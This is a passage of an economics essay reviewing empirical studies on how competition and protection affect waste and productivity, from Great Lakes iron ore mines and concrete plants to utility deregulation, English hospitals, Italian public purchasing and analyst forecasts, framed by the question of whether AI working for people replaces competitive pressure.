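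These rules wasted labour and left machines idle. Suppose a mine's machines run for 60 percent of the day and burn half as much fuel idle as running. If operators start doing simple repairs, the machines might run for 80 percent of the day, which raises output by a third. As a share of what the machines would burn running all day, fuel use rises only from 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so each unit of fuel yields 19 percent more ore. If the mine also needs a quarter fewer workers, output per worker rises by 78 percent.

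Fuel records support this account. The furnaces that bake the pellets run at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit and stay on during short stoppages, as do the diesel trucks, but crews can switch off some of the electrical machinery. If the mines improved by reducing stoppages, they should have saved furnace fuel and diesel per ton of ore, but not much electricity. Between 1982 and 1987, American ore output rose by 45 percent. Mines used only about 3 percent more furnace fuel and over 15 percent less vehicle fuel, while their electricity use rose slightly faster than output.

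At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, managers estimated that for every five operators allowed to look after their own machines, they could do without two repair workers. Employment there fell by half during the crisis and its aftermath, though output returned to its old level. Repair workers fell from about 50 percent of the workforce to about 25 percent, so for every 100 people who had worked there before, the number doing repairs fell from about 50 to 12 or 13.

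Nobody knows how much of the gain came from the work rules, because miners also changed their habits voluntarily and left no record. Schmitz told Wirtz (2003), in an interview for *Mining for Missing Links*, that he thought it was a large part but could not give a number. Wirtz adds that managers in the steel industry introduced narrow job classes around 1900, under the influence of the industrial engineer Frederick Taylor, and that workers opposed the change. Over time the two sides swapped positions. Some of the waste may therefore have begun as a deliberate choice that later managers had too little reason to undo.

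### Threatened mines and safe ones

Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic in the early 1980s but hardly at all around the Pacific. Iron ore is expensive to ship, so mines that supplied Atlantic steelmakers came under much more pressure than Pacific ones. In *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002) used the Pacific mines as a comparison group and found that most Atlantic producers doubled their labour productivity, while Pacific producers improved very little. A worldwide advance in mining methods wouldn't explain this difference, because it would have helped both groups.

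Although Brazil lies on the Atlantic, its mines were in little danger because they had low costs and good ore, and they were undercutting everyone else. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Striking Relationship* therefore groups Brazil in its charts with Australia and India, where mines faced little or no extra pressure. The threatened group consists of Canada, France, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. According to Wirtz, Brazil's productivity did not improve during the 1980s. An earlier paper, *Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2000), sorted countries by how likely their mines were to close. Productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent where the threat was large, and little or not at all where there was none.

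Brazil's mines competed as hard as anyone's, so competing was apparently not enough to make a mine improve; its people also had to believe they might lose. American steel firms had much better new technology to adopt in the 1980s than the ore mines did, yet their labour productivity rose by 63 percent from 1980 to 1988, compared with 103 percent in iron ore. Schmitz points out that nobody doubted the steel industry would survive in some form.

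The safe mines' lack of progress would mean little if they had no waste to remove. An Australian mine called Robe River suggests that a mine can have a lot of waste even when it isn't under threat, and that a determined owner can remove it without pressure from a rival. In 1986 its new owners, who had replaced the senior managers, abruptly abolished its restrictive work rules, despite resistance from the union leadership and the regional government. Over the next five years, output rose by about 75 percent and labour productivity tripled. The Australian industry was not in crisis, and no other mine there made the same change for many years.

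### Mistake or bargain

In Greenwood and Weiss's explanation, nobody at the Great Lakes mines had made a mistake. They model a mine and its union bargaining over a monopoly profit. The owners want money, and the union wants good wages, an easier working day and plenty of members. The two sides settle on the terms that maximize the owners' profit multiplied by the union's satisfaction, so neither can do better without hurting the other. When Brazilian ore shrinks the profit, the union has to accept fewer members and harder work, and productivity rises.

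The model, fitted to Canadian data, reproduces the 68 percent rise in output per hour and the 42 percent rise in output relative to all inputs. A version with no union predicts gains of 3 percent and 1 percent. The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Greenwood and Weiss chose seven parameters to match eight figures. They also assumed that the two sides would bargain efficiently, so the fit cannot show that the bargaining was efficient.

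Schmitz had already considered whether workers were taking part of the profit as idle time, and he thought this explanation was badly incomplete. Workers who wanted to rest had no reason to leave the machinery idle too. "Work practices clearly led to money being flushed down the toilet," he wrote. The owners could have paid the workers to keep the machines running and still made more money. He suggested that the groups involved may have disagreed over how to divide the gain or not trusted each other to keep a bargain. A town might also have raised its taxes once the mine became more profitable.

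A dispute at Minntac shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations. When shifts changed, machines could stand idle for 15 to 30 minutes, or 3 to 6 percent of an eight-hour shift, while workers travelled to and from a fixed changeover point. Management wanted each worker to hand over at the machine and was willing to pay for the extra time. The union still objected, and an arbitrator sided with management in 1987. Greenwood and Weiss see the objection as evidence that the union cared about effort and jobs, since the change would save labour equivalent to four jobs, according to the arbitration papers. But up to 6 percent of a machine's working day seems far too much to lose to protect four jobs, which supports Schmitz.

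Under either explanation, managers could have understood how a mine works. They could see that the machines were idle, and they estimated the cost of the repair rules once they wanted to know it.

Schmitz (2012), in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, found the same pattern in other American industries. Cement makers had strong unions and similar work rules until foreign producers offered cement on the West Coast and the Gulf of Mexico at half the American price. The rules loosened, and labour productivity doubled within a few years. The law also allowed a sugar cartel from 1934 to 1974. Factories and farmers received quotas that they generally could not sell, so production stayed in places that no longer suited it. Schmitz estimates the resulting waste at 20 to 30 percent of the industry's profits. For iron ore and cement, he puts the waste from work rules at roughly 20 percent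 of value added, meaning revenue minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs.

These histories probably exaggerate the harm protection typically does, because historians tend to study industries that changed dramatically when their monopoly collapsed. A protected industry that had stayed efficient would have had little to improve, so historians would have had less reason to write about it.

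### Three hundred concrete markets

Ready-mix concrete begins to harden in the truck, so a plant can serve only nearby customers. The United States therefore has hundreds of separate markets for almost the same product, with different numbers of competing plants. Backus studied about 300 of these markets using census records from 1982, 1987 and 1992. The records give output in cubic yards, so charging higher prices does not make a plant look more productive.

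An efficient plant may discourage others from opening nearby, so simply counting its rivals would be misleading. Backus therefore used only the variation in competition that local demand could explain, measuring demand by building permits and public spending on roads. Increasing competition by one standard deviation, or about 85 percent more plants per square mile, raised productivity by about 4 percent.

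About a third of the plants in this industry disappeared between one five-year census and the next, so selection could have had a large effect. To measure it, Backus assumed that owners decide whether to close using what they know at the time, and that they can't foresee later changes in a plant's underlying productivity. If so, comparing surviving plants that had the same underlying productivity at the previous census removes the distortion caused by closures. Of the 4 percent gain, about 3.4 points came from higher productivity at individual plants. Selection contributed about 0.3 points and the movement of output to better plants about 0.25, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

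Backus also looked at the most productive plants, a test that needs fewer assumptions. Closing weak plants raises productivity at the bottom of the range but not at the top. In the data, 10 percent more plants per square mile went with productivity about half a percent higher at both ends, so closures alone could not have produced the gains.

Chad Syverson had assumed the opposite in a 2004 study of the same industry. In Syverson's model, each plant has a fixed level of productivity and tougher markets drive out the least productive. This fits the finding that productivity varies less between plants where competition is stronger. But productivity would also vary less if fear of bankruptcy made the weakest plants improve. Syverson acknowledged that both effects probably matter and did not try to measure their relative size.

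Backus's evidence for a treatment effect comes mostly from comparing different places. When he followed the same plants over time, the estimate was similar but far too imprecise to be useful, so he did not observe plants improving after a rival opened. Deliveries may also be shorter where plants are close together, which would let each truck carry more concrete in a day. Backus checked that his three measures of demand gave consistent answers, but that check could miss a problem common to all three.

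Plants in denser markets specialised more in concrete and used more management hours per hour of production work. Backus suspects that owners can supervise better when they have rivals to compare themselves with, though he learned nothing more from a survey of management practices.

The average market in the study had more than 13 plants, so most plants already had rivals. The 4 percent figure is therefore the difference between facing more competition and facing less, and it is a poor guide to what happens when an organisation has no rivals.

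### Managers whom nobody can easily replace

Robe River improved because new owners wanted it to, and Alchian and Kessel had expected takeovers to discipline monopolies in the same way. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states made takeovers harder by passing business combination laws. Under these laws, a raider who bought a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling off its assets. Raiders in the 1980s often relied on selling assets to repay what they had borrowed for the purchase, so a long delay could ruin a bid.

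Each of these state laws covers companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories are. Two factories in New York, for example, might belong to different companies, one incorporated in Delaware and the other in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers became safer from takeover. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) made comparisons of this kind using records from individual American factories.

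After a law passed, wages in the protected companies' plants rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size stayed about the same. Productivity and the return on capital fell. The managers seem to have avoided the upheaval of closing and opening plants, and they may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this a quiet life, after Hicks's remark. Some economists had expected protected managers to build empires, which would have meant keeping the old plants and adding new ones.

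A manager who is safe from takeover may still have to worry about rivals. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested whether this made a difference, using the same 30 laws and 10,960 companies. They measured concentration by squaring each firm's share of its industry's sales and adding up the results. Ten equal firms give 0.1, and two firms with shares of 80 and 20 percent give 0.68. Their equation then allows a law's effect to depend on this index, H:

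effect of the law = β₁ + β₃H

Here β₁ is the effect in an industry so competitive that H is close to zero, and β₃ is how much the effect changes as the industry becomes more concentrated. To estimate both, they compared the change in profits at firms covered by a law with the change at firms not yet covered, and checked whether the difference was larger in concentrated industries.

Laws protecting managers from takeover reduced profits much more in industries with little competition. The average firm earned about $7.40 a year before depreciation on every $100 of assets, and such a law reduced this by about 60 cents. The loss was $1.50 in the least competitive fifth of industries and 10 cents in the most competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only in industries with little competition. Giroud and Mueller found no sign of empire building in those industries. They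 concluded that managers with neither raiders nor rivals to fear had stopped haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments.

Todd Gormley and David Matsa later used the same kind of law to study risk. They found that protected managers took steps that made their companies safer but less valuable, including buying businesses in unrelated industries. This fits only partly with the idea that protected managers prefer a quiet life, because acquiring a company takes work. A manager whose career depends on one firm may want to reduce its risk more than shareholders do, because shareholders can spread their money across many firms. Such a manager may judge the risks correctly and still choose against the owners' interests.

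### Whether the laws changed much

Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry objected in 2018 that a business combination law makes managers safer only if they were vulnerable beforehand, and many were not. Some states already had other antitakeover laws. Many boards could also use a "poison pill", which makes a takeover extremely expensive by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a raider's stake passes a set limit. Delaware's highest court had approved this defence in 1985, three years before the state passed its own law, so a study that treats 1988 as the year Delaware managers became safe may have the wrong date. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for such differences in nine earlier studies that used the laws, the conclusions changed substantially.

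Some companies had also asked for the laws that protected them from takeover. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that Greyhound executives all but wrote Arizona's law and that the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. A firm that expects a takeover bid may already be in trouble, so its later decline might have little to do with the law. But the other companies in the state did not choose the law's timing, and Giroud and Mueller found no sign that profits began to fall before the laws passed.

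The staggered dates can also bias the estimates, because regressions like these partly compare firms in states that acted late with firms in states that acted early. If firms in the early states are still declining, a new law can look less harmful than it is, and if they are recovering, it can look more harmful.

Investors seemed to think the laws mattered. Giroud and Mueller found that share prices fell around the first newspaper reports of each law, by 0.32 percent on average relative to what the wider market would predict, and by 0.67 percent in the most concentrated third of industries. In the most competitive third, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. But share prices could have fallen even if nobody expected managers to grow lazy, because such laws also make shareholders less likely to sell to a raider at a high price.

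The evidence that managers grow careless when they are safe from takeover is therefore weaker than the evidence from iron ore. The most persuasive part of the takeover evidence is the contrast between competitive and concentrated industries, because a mistake about when managers became safe would not obviously produce it. That contrast still depends on laws whose practical effect is disputed, and Robe River is only one mine.

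### Costs, effort and forecasts

The mining and concrete studies measure how much an organisation produces from its inputs. The takeover studies add wages, profits and choices that managers may prefer to avoid, such as closing a factory. Together they give good reason to think that protection can raise costs and let people put off unpleasant decisions. They contain almost no evidence on whether protected people hold less accurate beliefs. The records would look the same whether a manager kept a plant open because he misjudged its prospects or because he knew it should close but dreaded closing it.

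In most of these cases, one person's comfort also came at another's expense. Managers spent shareholders' money, and unions and towns took a share of the mines' profits. But if a person whose AI competes for her slackens, she spends only her own resources. A fall in tons of ore mined per hour is also little help in estimating how much Bob's community would waste by acting on false beliefs.

The iron ore industry made at least one large error of judgement. Inland Steel opened its new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s because forecasters expected steel production to grow strongly, and the market collapsed within a few years. But the forecast was about steel, which faced foreign competition, so the error can't simply be blamed on the mines' protection.

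A better test would be whether the people sharing the mines' profits saw the danger coming. In 2012, Schmitz asked why unions and other groups in the iron ore and cement industries had pushed costs so high that foreign producers could undercut domestic ones. They might have known that the good years would end and decided to take what they could. They might have expected the government to keep foreign producers out. Or they might not have seen the danger, which would be the clearest sign that protection had made their judgement worse. Schmitz did not know which explanation was right, and he did not pursue the question because the waste was the same in each case.

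## Regulated monopolies and public bodies

For most of the twentieth century, American electricity companies could pass much of the cost of their waste on to customers, unlike the iron ore mines, which paid for some of their own. They could do this because most were privately owned monopolies, and state regulators based their prices on what they spent.

### Why a utility might not bother to bargain

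Under cost-of-service regulation, often called cost-plus, a state commission periodically audits the company and sets a price that covers its approved running costs and gives investors a fixed return on their investment in plants and equipment. The price usually stays the same until the next audit, so the company can keep any savings it makes in the meantime. After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, many states removed this incentive to save on fuel by letting companies adjust their prices automatically as fuel costs changed.

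Suppose a company burns a million tons of coal a year at $40 a ton, and hard bargaining would bring the price down to $36. If the company sells its electricity at a market price, it keeps the $4 million it saves each year. If a commission has fixed its price until an audit in 18 months, the company keeps $6 million in total. If its price adjusts automatically to what it spends on coal, it keeps nothing, and its managers gain nothing from an unpleasant negotiation. The last case is closest to that of a person whose AI competes for them, except that the AI's earnings, rather than customers, cover the person's mistakes.

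A commission can refuse to pay for imprudent spending, but it first has to recognise that the spending was imprudent. It faces the same difficulty as an owner who cannot tell a lazy manager from an unlucky one.

Some of the waste under this system was deliberate. In 1962, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that a company will favour expensive equipment if regulators let it earn more on its capital than the capital costs. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, found signs of this in how power plants met limits on sulphur pollution. Regulated plants were more likely to install scrubbers, which cost about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal plant. Deregulated plants more often switched to low-sulphur coal. Installing scrubbers may have been a shrewd decision for the company's investors, so it isn't good evidence that protection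 makes people careless.

### Power plants that expected competition

In the 1990s, many states decided to make power plants compete by bidding to supply electricity. Plants that bid too high would run less often. By 1998, every state had at least held hearings on the idea, but California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 discouraged those that had not yet acted. Researchers could therefore compare plants in states that adopted the reform with plants in states that considered it but did not adopt it.

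*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) uses records of large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999 to compare private plants in states that adopted the reforms with private plants elsewhere, and with government and cooperative plants, which the reforms hardly affected. For the same output, private plants in reforming states cut their labour and other non-fuel costs by 3 to 5 percent relative to other private plants, and by 6 to 12 percent relative to government and cooperative plants.

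When a study holds output constant, luck can still be mistaken for good management, because a plant that happens to have few breakdowns one year needs fewer repairs and also produces more electricity. Fabrizio and colleagues therefore used only the changes in output that statewide electricity demand could explain. Without this correction, some of the estimated savings would have been nearly twice as large.

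The companies also owned power lines, which remained monopolies. If their managers had simply become better at controlling costs, the cost of running the lines should have fallen too. From 1990 to 1996, the cost of generating a unit of electricity fell by 13.5 percent at companies in reforming states and by 5.1 percent at other companies, while the cost of transmitting and distributing it changed by similar amounts in both groups. There is still about a 6 percent probability that the difference in generating costs arose by chance.

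Most of these savings came before competition began. Fabrizio and colleagues counted a state as reforming from its first formal hearings, and plants generally dropped out of their data when a utility sold them. In 1994, when Massachusetts had just begun its hearings, Boston Edison told investors that it was controlling costs because of "current and anticipated competitive pressure". The plants, like the iron ore mines, improved when their managers thought they might lose.

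But many states also froze electricity prices while they debated the reforms, so companies could keep what they saved for longer than usual. If regulators had frozen a monopoly's prices for ten years, it would have had much the same reason to save, even if it never expected a rival. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the price freezes and how much came from fear of rivals.

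Although costs fell in deregulated markets, the gap between costs and prices grew by even more, so customers paid higher prices. This does not count against the finding that plants became better run.

### The price of coal

Fuel makes up about 80 percent of a fossil-fuel plant's variable costs, so buying it well matters more than cutting payroll. Cicala studied plants that utilities had sold or moved into unregulated companies, and matched them with similar nearby plants that stayed regulated. The deregulated plants paid 12 percent less for coal than they would have paid under regulation, a saving of about $1 billion a year. The price they paid for gas didn't change.

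The same monopolies had owned both kinds of plant, and the same commissions had audited them. Cicala's explanation is that regulators could check gas prices more easily. One delivery of gas is much like another, and anyone can look up the price in regional markets. Coal varies, each plant needs coal that suits its equipment, and buyers and mines keep their contracts confidential, so a company that overpaid for coal could claim that its plant had special requirements.

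Some of the saving was a real gain, not just a transfer from mines to power companies. Deregulated plants bought from mines that needed about 25 percent less labour to dig the same amount of coal, with seams about 30 percent thicker and 50 percent closer to the surface. Plants in coal-producing states had also been buying local coal, probably because regulators wanted to protect mining jobs. After deregulation, plants that had bought coal from within their state increased their purchases from other states by about 25 percent relative to similar regulated plants. Managers of those plants may already have known that better coal was available.

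In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, a comment on Cicala's article, Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) showed that much of the 12 percent came from one company. Seven of the 87 deregulated plants belonged to Commonwealth Edison of Illinois, and the price they paid had fallen enormously. A few such plants can dominate an average. If 80 plants cut the price they pay by 5 percent and seven cut it by 60 percent, the average cut is over 9 percent, or about 12 percent on the logarithmic scale that both studies used. Using methods that give less weight to extreme cases, Han and colleagues estimated the effect of deregulation at 3 to 5 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

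Commonwealth Edison signed long-term coal contracts with two western mines in the 1970s, which was reasonable during an energy crisis, even though it turned out badly. Its later conduct is harder to defend. When coal became much cheaper in the 1980s, other utilities renegotiated their contracts or paid to get out of them, but Commonwealth Edison only delayed its deliveries and paid for coal that stayed in the ground. In 1990 it was paying $55.62 a ton for coal that Detroit Edison bought from the same mine for $30.16.

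The company finally renegotiated in 1992, three years before Illinois held its first hearing on deregulation. The city of Chicago, state officials and the newspapers had been complaining about its coal costs since 1988, and the state commission was investigating those costs. A settlement in 1993 made the company refund part of what it had overspent. So the monopoly began to bargain once it expected to pay for its mistakes, even though it had no prospect of a rival.

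Cicala replied under the same title, *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2021). He agreed that the plants that had been paying the most for fuel had a strong influence on the average, but argued that their contracts were unusual and their response to deregulation was not. Both coal and gas plants cut the price they paid for fuel by as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbours. On this view, excluding the plants that had paid the most leaves out those that deregulation could help most.

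Both sides are partly right. The smaller figure is better for predicting what deregulation will do for a typical plant. The extreme cases help show what protection makes possible, because a company with close rivals could hardly have paid nearly twice its neighbour's price for coal for years. But unusually expensive contracts tend to get cheaper eventually, whatever the regulator does. The best check would be a comparison with regulated plants that had equally bad contracts, and Han and colleagues could not find such a group.

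### Reactors that ran more, and whether they were safe

Nuclear reactors are expensive to build and cheap to run, so their owners profit most by running them as much as possible. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from an extra hour of operation at a typical plant at about $120,000. At that rate, finishing a refuelling ten days early is worth nearly $29 million. Customers bore most of the cost of a slow refuelling under cost-plus regulation, but shareholders bore most of it after deregulation.

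Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of America's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. The extra electricity was worth $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the increase in output. Few reactors opened or closed in this period, so the increase came from existing reactors performing better, rather than from better reactors replacing worse ones.

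An owner could also have kept a reactor running by postponing repairs, which would make it look efficient while raising the risk of failure. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore compared the safety records of reactors that utilities had sold with those of reactors they had kept. She looked at unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure, and found that safety had improved at the reactors that were sold.

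In a summary for general readers, Hausman (2014) suggested that profit and safety might go together here because a malfunction can close a reactor for weeks, and a regulator can order it to stay closed. An owner who wants to sell electricity therefore has good reason to maintain the reactor. She thought this depended on a strict regulator, and that owners might neglect repairs at a reactor that was about to close for good. These records also don't measure the risk of a catastrophe, whose full cost the owner would not have to pay.

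The improvement in safety is less certain than the increase in output. *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems in how researchers had used the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was indistinguishable from zero when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Neither result suggests that the new owners' increase in output led to more frequent accidents.

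### Ownership or competition

Electricity reforms often changed who owned a plant as well as whether it had rivals, so many of the most impressive figures are hard to interpret. *Productivity and competition* (2015), a review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an estimate that productivity in British electricity, gas and water grew by over 10 percent a year in the 1990s after reforms that introduced competition. Those industries had also recently been privatised, and the new owners might have cut staff even without competitors.

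Comparing organisations with the same kind of owner helps separate the effect of competition from that of ownership. In 1977, Walter Primeaux compared American electricity companies owned by cities, a few of which had a competitor. Fabrizio and colleagues report that he found significantly lower costs per unit of electricity at the companies with a competitor than at similar ones with a monopoly. Competition can therefore reduce costs even when a government owns the company.

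Brazil's iron ore mines offer the opposite comparison, because only some of them changed owners. The mines faced little pressure in the 1980s and did not improve. In the 1990s the government sold its mining companies, including the giant now called Vale. James Schmitz and Arilton Teixeira reported in 2008 that productivity then rose sharply, both at the former state mines and at mines that had always been private.

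A change of ownership can't explain the improvement at the private mines. A likely explanation is that the state company had put little competitive pressure on the rest of the industry while it was inefficient, and that the private mines had to improve when it did. If so, private ownership had not been enough to make them efficient while their largest rival was inefficient. But Brazil also opened its economy to foreign trade and brought very high inflation under control in the same decade, and both changes could have helped every mine in the country.

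### Hospitals that compete for patients

A badly run public hospital does not usually go bankrupt, and its managers do not share in any profits. If nearby rivals still make it better, competition can work without the threat of bankruptcy. England is a good place to test this because the government has tried two kinds of hospital competition there.

*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) uses electoral politics to separate the effect of having many neighbouring hospitals from the other ways big cities differ from small towns. The central government decides which English hospitals open and close, and closing one can lose it votes. In 2001, for instance, a junior minister lost his seat to a retired doctor who was campaigning against cuts at Kidderminster's hospital. Governments therefore rarely close hospitals where they expect a tight race, so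 these areas end up with more hospitals than they otherwise would, for reasons unrelated to how well the neighbouring hospitals are managed.

Bloom, Propper and colleagues scored hospital management with a survey. In the 2010 version of their study, one more rival raised a hospital's score by a third of a standard deviation and reduced deaths from emergency heart attacks by 10.7 percent. If 15 in every 100 such patients would otherwise have died, that reduction would save between one and two of them. Because market competition does not determine which hospitals survive, this is probably another treatment effect. The method assumes that closely contested districts get no other favours that would improve their hospitals, such as extra money.

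Researchers like to judge hospitals by how their heart-attack patients fare because ambulances generally take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones. But if heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital, it is not obvious why competition would save them, an objection Allyson Pollock and colleagues made to related research in 2011. One answer is that hospitals compete for patients who need planned operations, and that the better management this requires helps every department. The higher management scores support that answer but don't prove it.

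A 2006 reform provided a second test. Patients gained the right to choose among five hospitals, and prices that hospitals had bargained over became fixed (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*). In *Death by Market Power* (2010; journal version 2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper used records from 162 hospitals to test whether care changed more where patients had a realistic choice. Patients there became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

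### When hospitals competed on price

In England's first hospital market, in the 1990s, competition seems instead to have made care worse. Local health authorities and some family doctors bought care for their patients and bargained with hospitals over the price. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Katherine Green reported in 2004 that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, tracked changes in competition over time as well as differences between places, and again found that more competition went with worse care. The 2008 journal version added that waiting times had fallen where competition was stronger.

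The buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times, but they knew little about how likely patients were to survive. A hospital could therefore win contracts by spending less on care that nobody was measuring.

When a hospital is paid a fixed price per patient, competition can determine whether better care increases its surplus. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients at £5,000 each, and each costs £4,500 to treat, so its surplus is £500,000. Better nursing would add £100 to the cost of each patient. If the hospital has no rivals and gains no patients by improving, better nursing reduces its surplus by £100,000. If it has rivals and attracts 300 of their patients, its surplus becomes 1,300 × £400, or £520,000, which is £20,000 more than before.

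Now suppose hospitals can set their own prices, and buyers notice prices but not nursing. If the hospital spends £100 less on each patient and lowers its price by £50, it may win the same 300 patients. Its surplus is then 1,300 × £550, or £715,000. A hospital with no rivals would gain only £100,000 from cutting its nursing, less than half as much as the hospital with rivals. Competition therefore increases the reward for bad care here, whereas in the first case it increased the reward for good care.

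The usual explanation for the conflicting English results is that prices were fixed in one period and negotiated in the other. That is probably part of the reason, but the two periods also differed in how much hospitals could spend and how much the public could learn about them. Fixed prices also do not guarantee good results. Carrie Colla and colleagues studied patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, which sets the prices it pays. They found in 2014 that competition reduced deaths from heart attacks, made no difference to emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements, and made care worse for people with dementia. People with dementia may struggle to compare hospitals or leave a bad one.

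More generally, competition helps only when the people choosing can see the quality that matters and act on it. Fixing the price helps because sellers can no longer win customers by cutting quality to charge less. Strict safety inspection has a similar effect on nuclear reactors, because an owner who skimps on maintenance risks losing the right to sell any electricity.

### Waste that benefits nobody

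In a 2009 study of Italian public purchasing, Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti distinguished active waste from passive waste. Active waste benefits the official who makes the decision, as when someone overpays for a computer in return for a bribe or gives a contract to a friend. Passive waste brings the official no benefit, and may happen because officials don't know what computers cost or otherwise lack the skill to buy well, because they have no reason to try, or because burdensome rules get in their way.

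The study compared what ministries, local governments, universities and other public bodies paid for ordinary goods such as paper and desktop computers. Some paid consistently more than others for equivalent items. If they had all paid the same prices as the body at the 10th percentile, ranked from lowest-paying to highest, their spending would have fallen by about a fifth.

To estimate how much of this waste was passive, the researchers used the arrival of a national purchasing agency, Consip. The agency negotiated a price for a particular item, and for a limited time any public body could order at that price. Suppose two officials have been paying €900 for a computer that Consip offers at €700. One who gets secret payments from the supplier will look for reasons not to use Consip, while one who has simply never shopped around will probably be glad of a good price that takes no work to find.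 The bodies that overpaid most were more likely to use the agency, whereas they should have avoided it if most waste were active. The researchers estimated that 83 percent of the waste was passive.

Passive waste is the closest thing in this literature to a measure of sloppiness. Slack gave the miners and managers in earlier studies a shorter day or a nicer office, but an official who overpays for a computer gets neither. Stigler could reply that not shopping around is a form of leisure, and for some officials it surely was. But checking the price of a common computer takes little time, so overpaying is still a bad decision by the public body's own stated ends. Some passive waste comes from burdensome rules, and even a careful official may be unable to avoid that part.

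The Italian study does not show that a lack of rivals caused the waste. None of these bodies sold anything in a market, so the study had no competitive group to compare them with. Some of them also bought well without any competition. Central ministries tended to pay more than semi-autonomous bodies such as universities, which suggests that how the state governs an office affects what it pays.

Consip's effect also suggests that some bad decisions can be corrected without competition or threats. The officials who had been overpaying faced no new penalty for it, but many of them made the better choice once it was easy to find.

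## Does competition correct beliefs and biases, or only raise effort?

The Italian officials who switched to Consip got cheaper computers without learning anything about computers. Cutting costs often takes only effort, such as haggling over the price of coal. But people in Bob's community could work hard and still waste their wealth by acting on false beliefs. If competition only makes people try harder, an AI that does the work replaces most of what its owner loses when competition ends. If competition also keeps people's beliefs accurate, the AI's effort does not obviously replace that.

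### Analysts with one rival fewer

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings for investors, and their forecasts are too high on average. Companies like optimistic forecasts, and the brokerage houses that employ analysts often want those companies' business, so an analyst's career depends partly on optimism as well as accuracy.

More rivals could make analysts more honest, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whom the company cannot influence. Once that person publishes bad news, the others have to follow. A larger group is also harder for the company to keep friendly. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst, wrote that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and others reported this only after Whitney had.

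Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied how forecasts for a stock change when fewer analysts cover it. If two brokerage houses merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the new firm usually lets one of them go, for reasons unrelated to the oil company's prospects. Hong and Kacperczyk found 15 such mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks, and compared forecasts for these stocks with forecasts for similar stocks in the year before and the year after each merger.

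The affected stocks lost about one analyst each. Forecasts for a typical stock had been too high by about 2.7 percent of the share price, and the error grew by 0.13 percentage points. For a $100 share, analysts who had overestimated annual earnings by $2.70 now overestimated them by $2.83. The change was small, but the typical stock had about 21 analysts, so losing one left plenty of competition. The error grew by 0.78 points for stocks that five or fewer analysts had covered, and hardly changed for stocks that more than 20 had covered. Forecasts from analysts at other firms rose by almost as much as those from the merged firms, so the error didn't grow only because the merged firms kept their more optimistic analysts.

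This is good evidence that rivals change what analysts publish. It is weaker evidence about what analysts believe, because an analyst who publishes a forecast of $5.50 a share may be well informed and privately expect $5. Accuracy and optimism could even move in opposite directions. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?*, which studies the same kind of merger, describes two possibilities. Analysts with fewer rivals may gather less information and make worse forecasts, or they may worry less about standing out, rely more on their own information, and make better ones.

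### Managers who misjudge inflation

The manager of an ordinary company has much less reason to mislead a researcher about inflation. Starting in late 2013, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar (2018), in *How Do Firms Form Their Expectations?*, surveyed the general managers of 3,144 New Zealand firms and asked how much prices in the whole economy had risen over the past year. The managers' average answer was 4.4 percent, when the true figure was about 1.4 percent. A separate survey of households gave an average of 3.1 percent, so managers, whose job includes setting prices, were further off on average than the general public. About a third of the managers were wrong by more than 5 percentage points.

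The advantage of managers with more competitors was tiny. Among firms similar in industry, size and several other respects, each additional competitor was associated with an error 0.006 points smaller, or 0.06 points for ten more competitors. The relationship looks stronger in Afrouzi's measure of managers' uncertainty about future inflation, which covers 1,661 firms. Doubling the number of competitors was associated with about 8 percent less uncertainty, so a manager with 16 competitors was about a fifth less uncertain than one with two. Both results compare different firms at one time, so something else about crowded markets could explain them.

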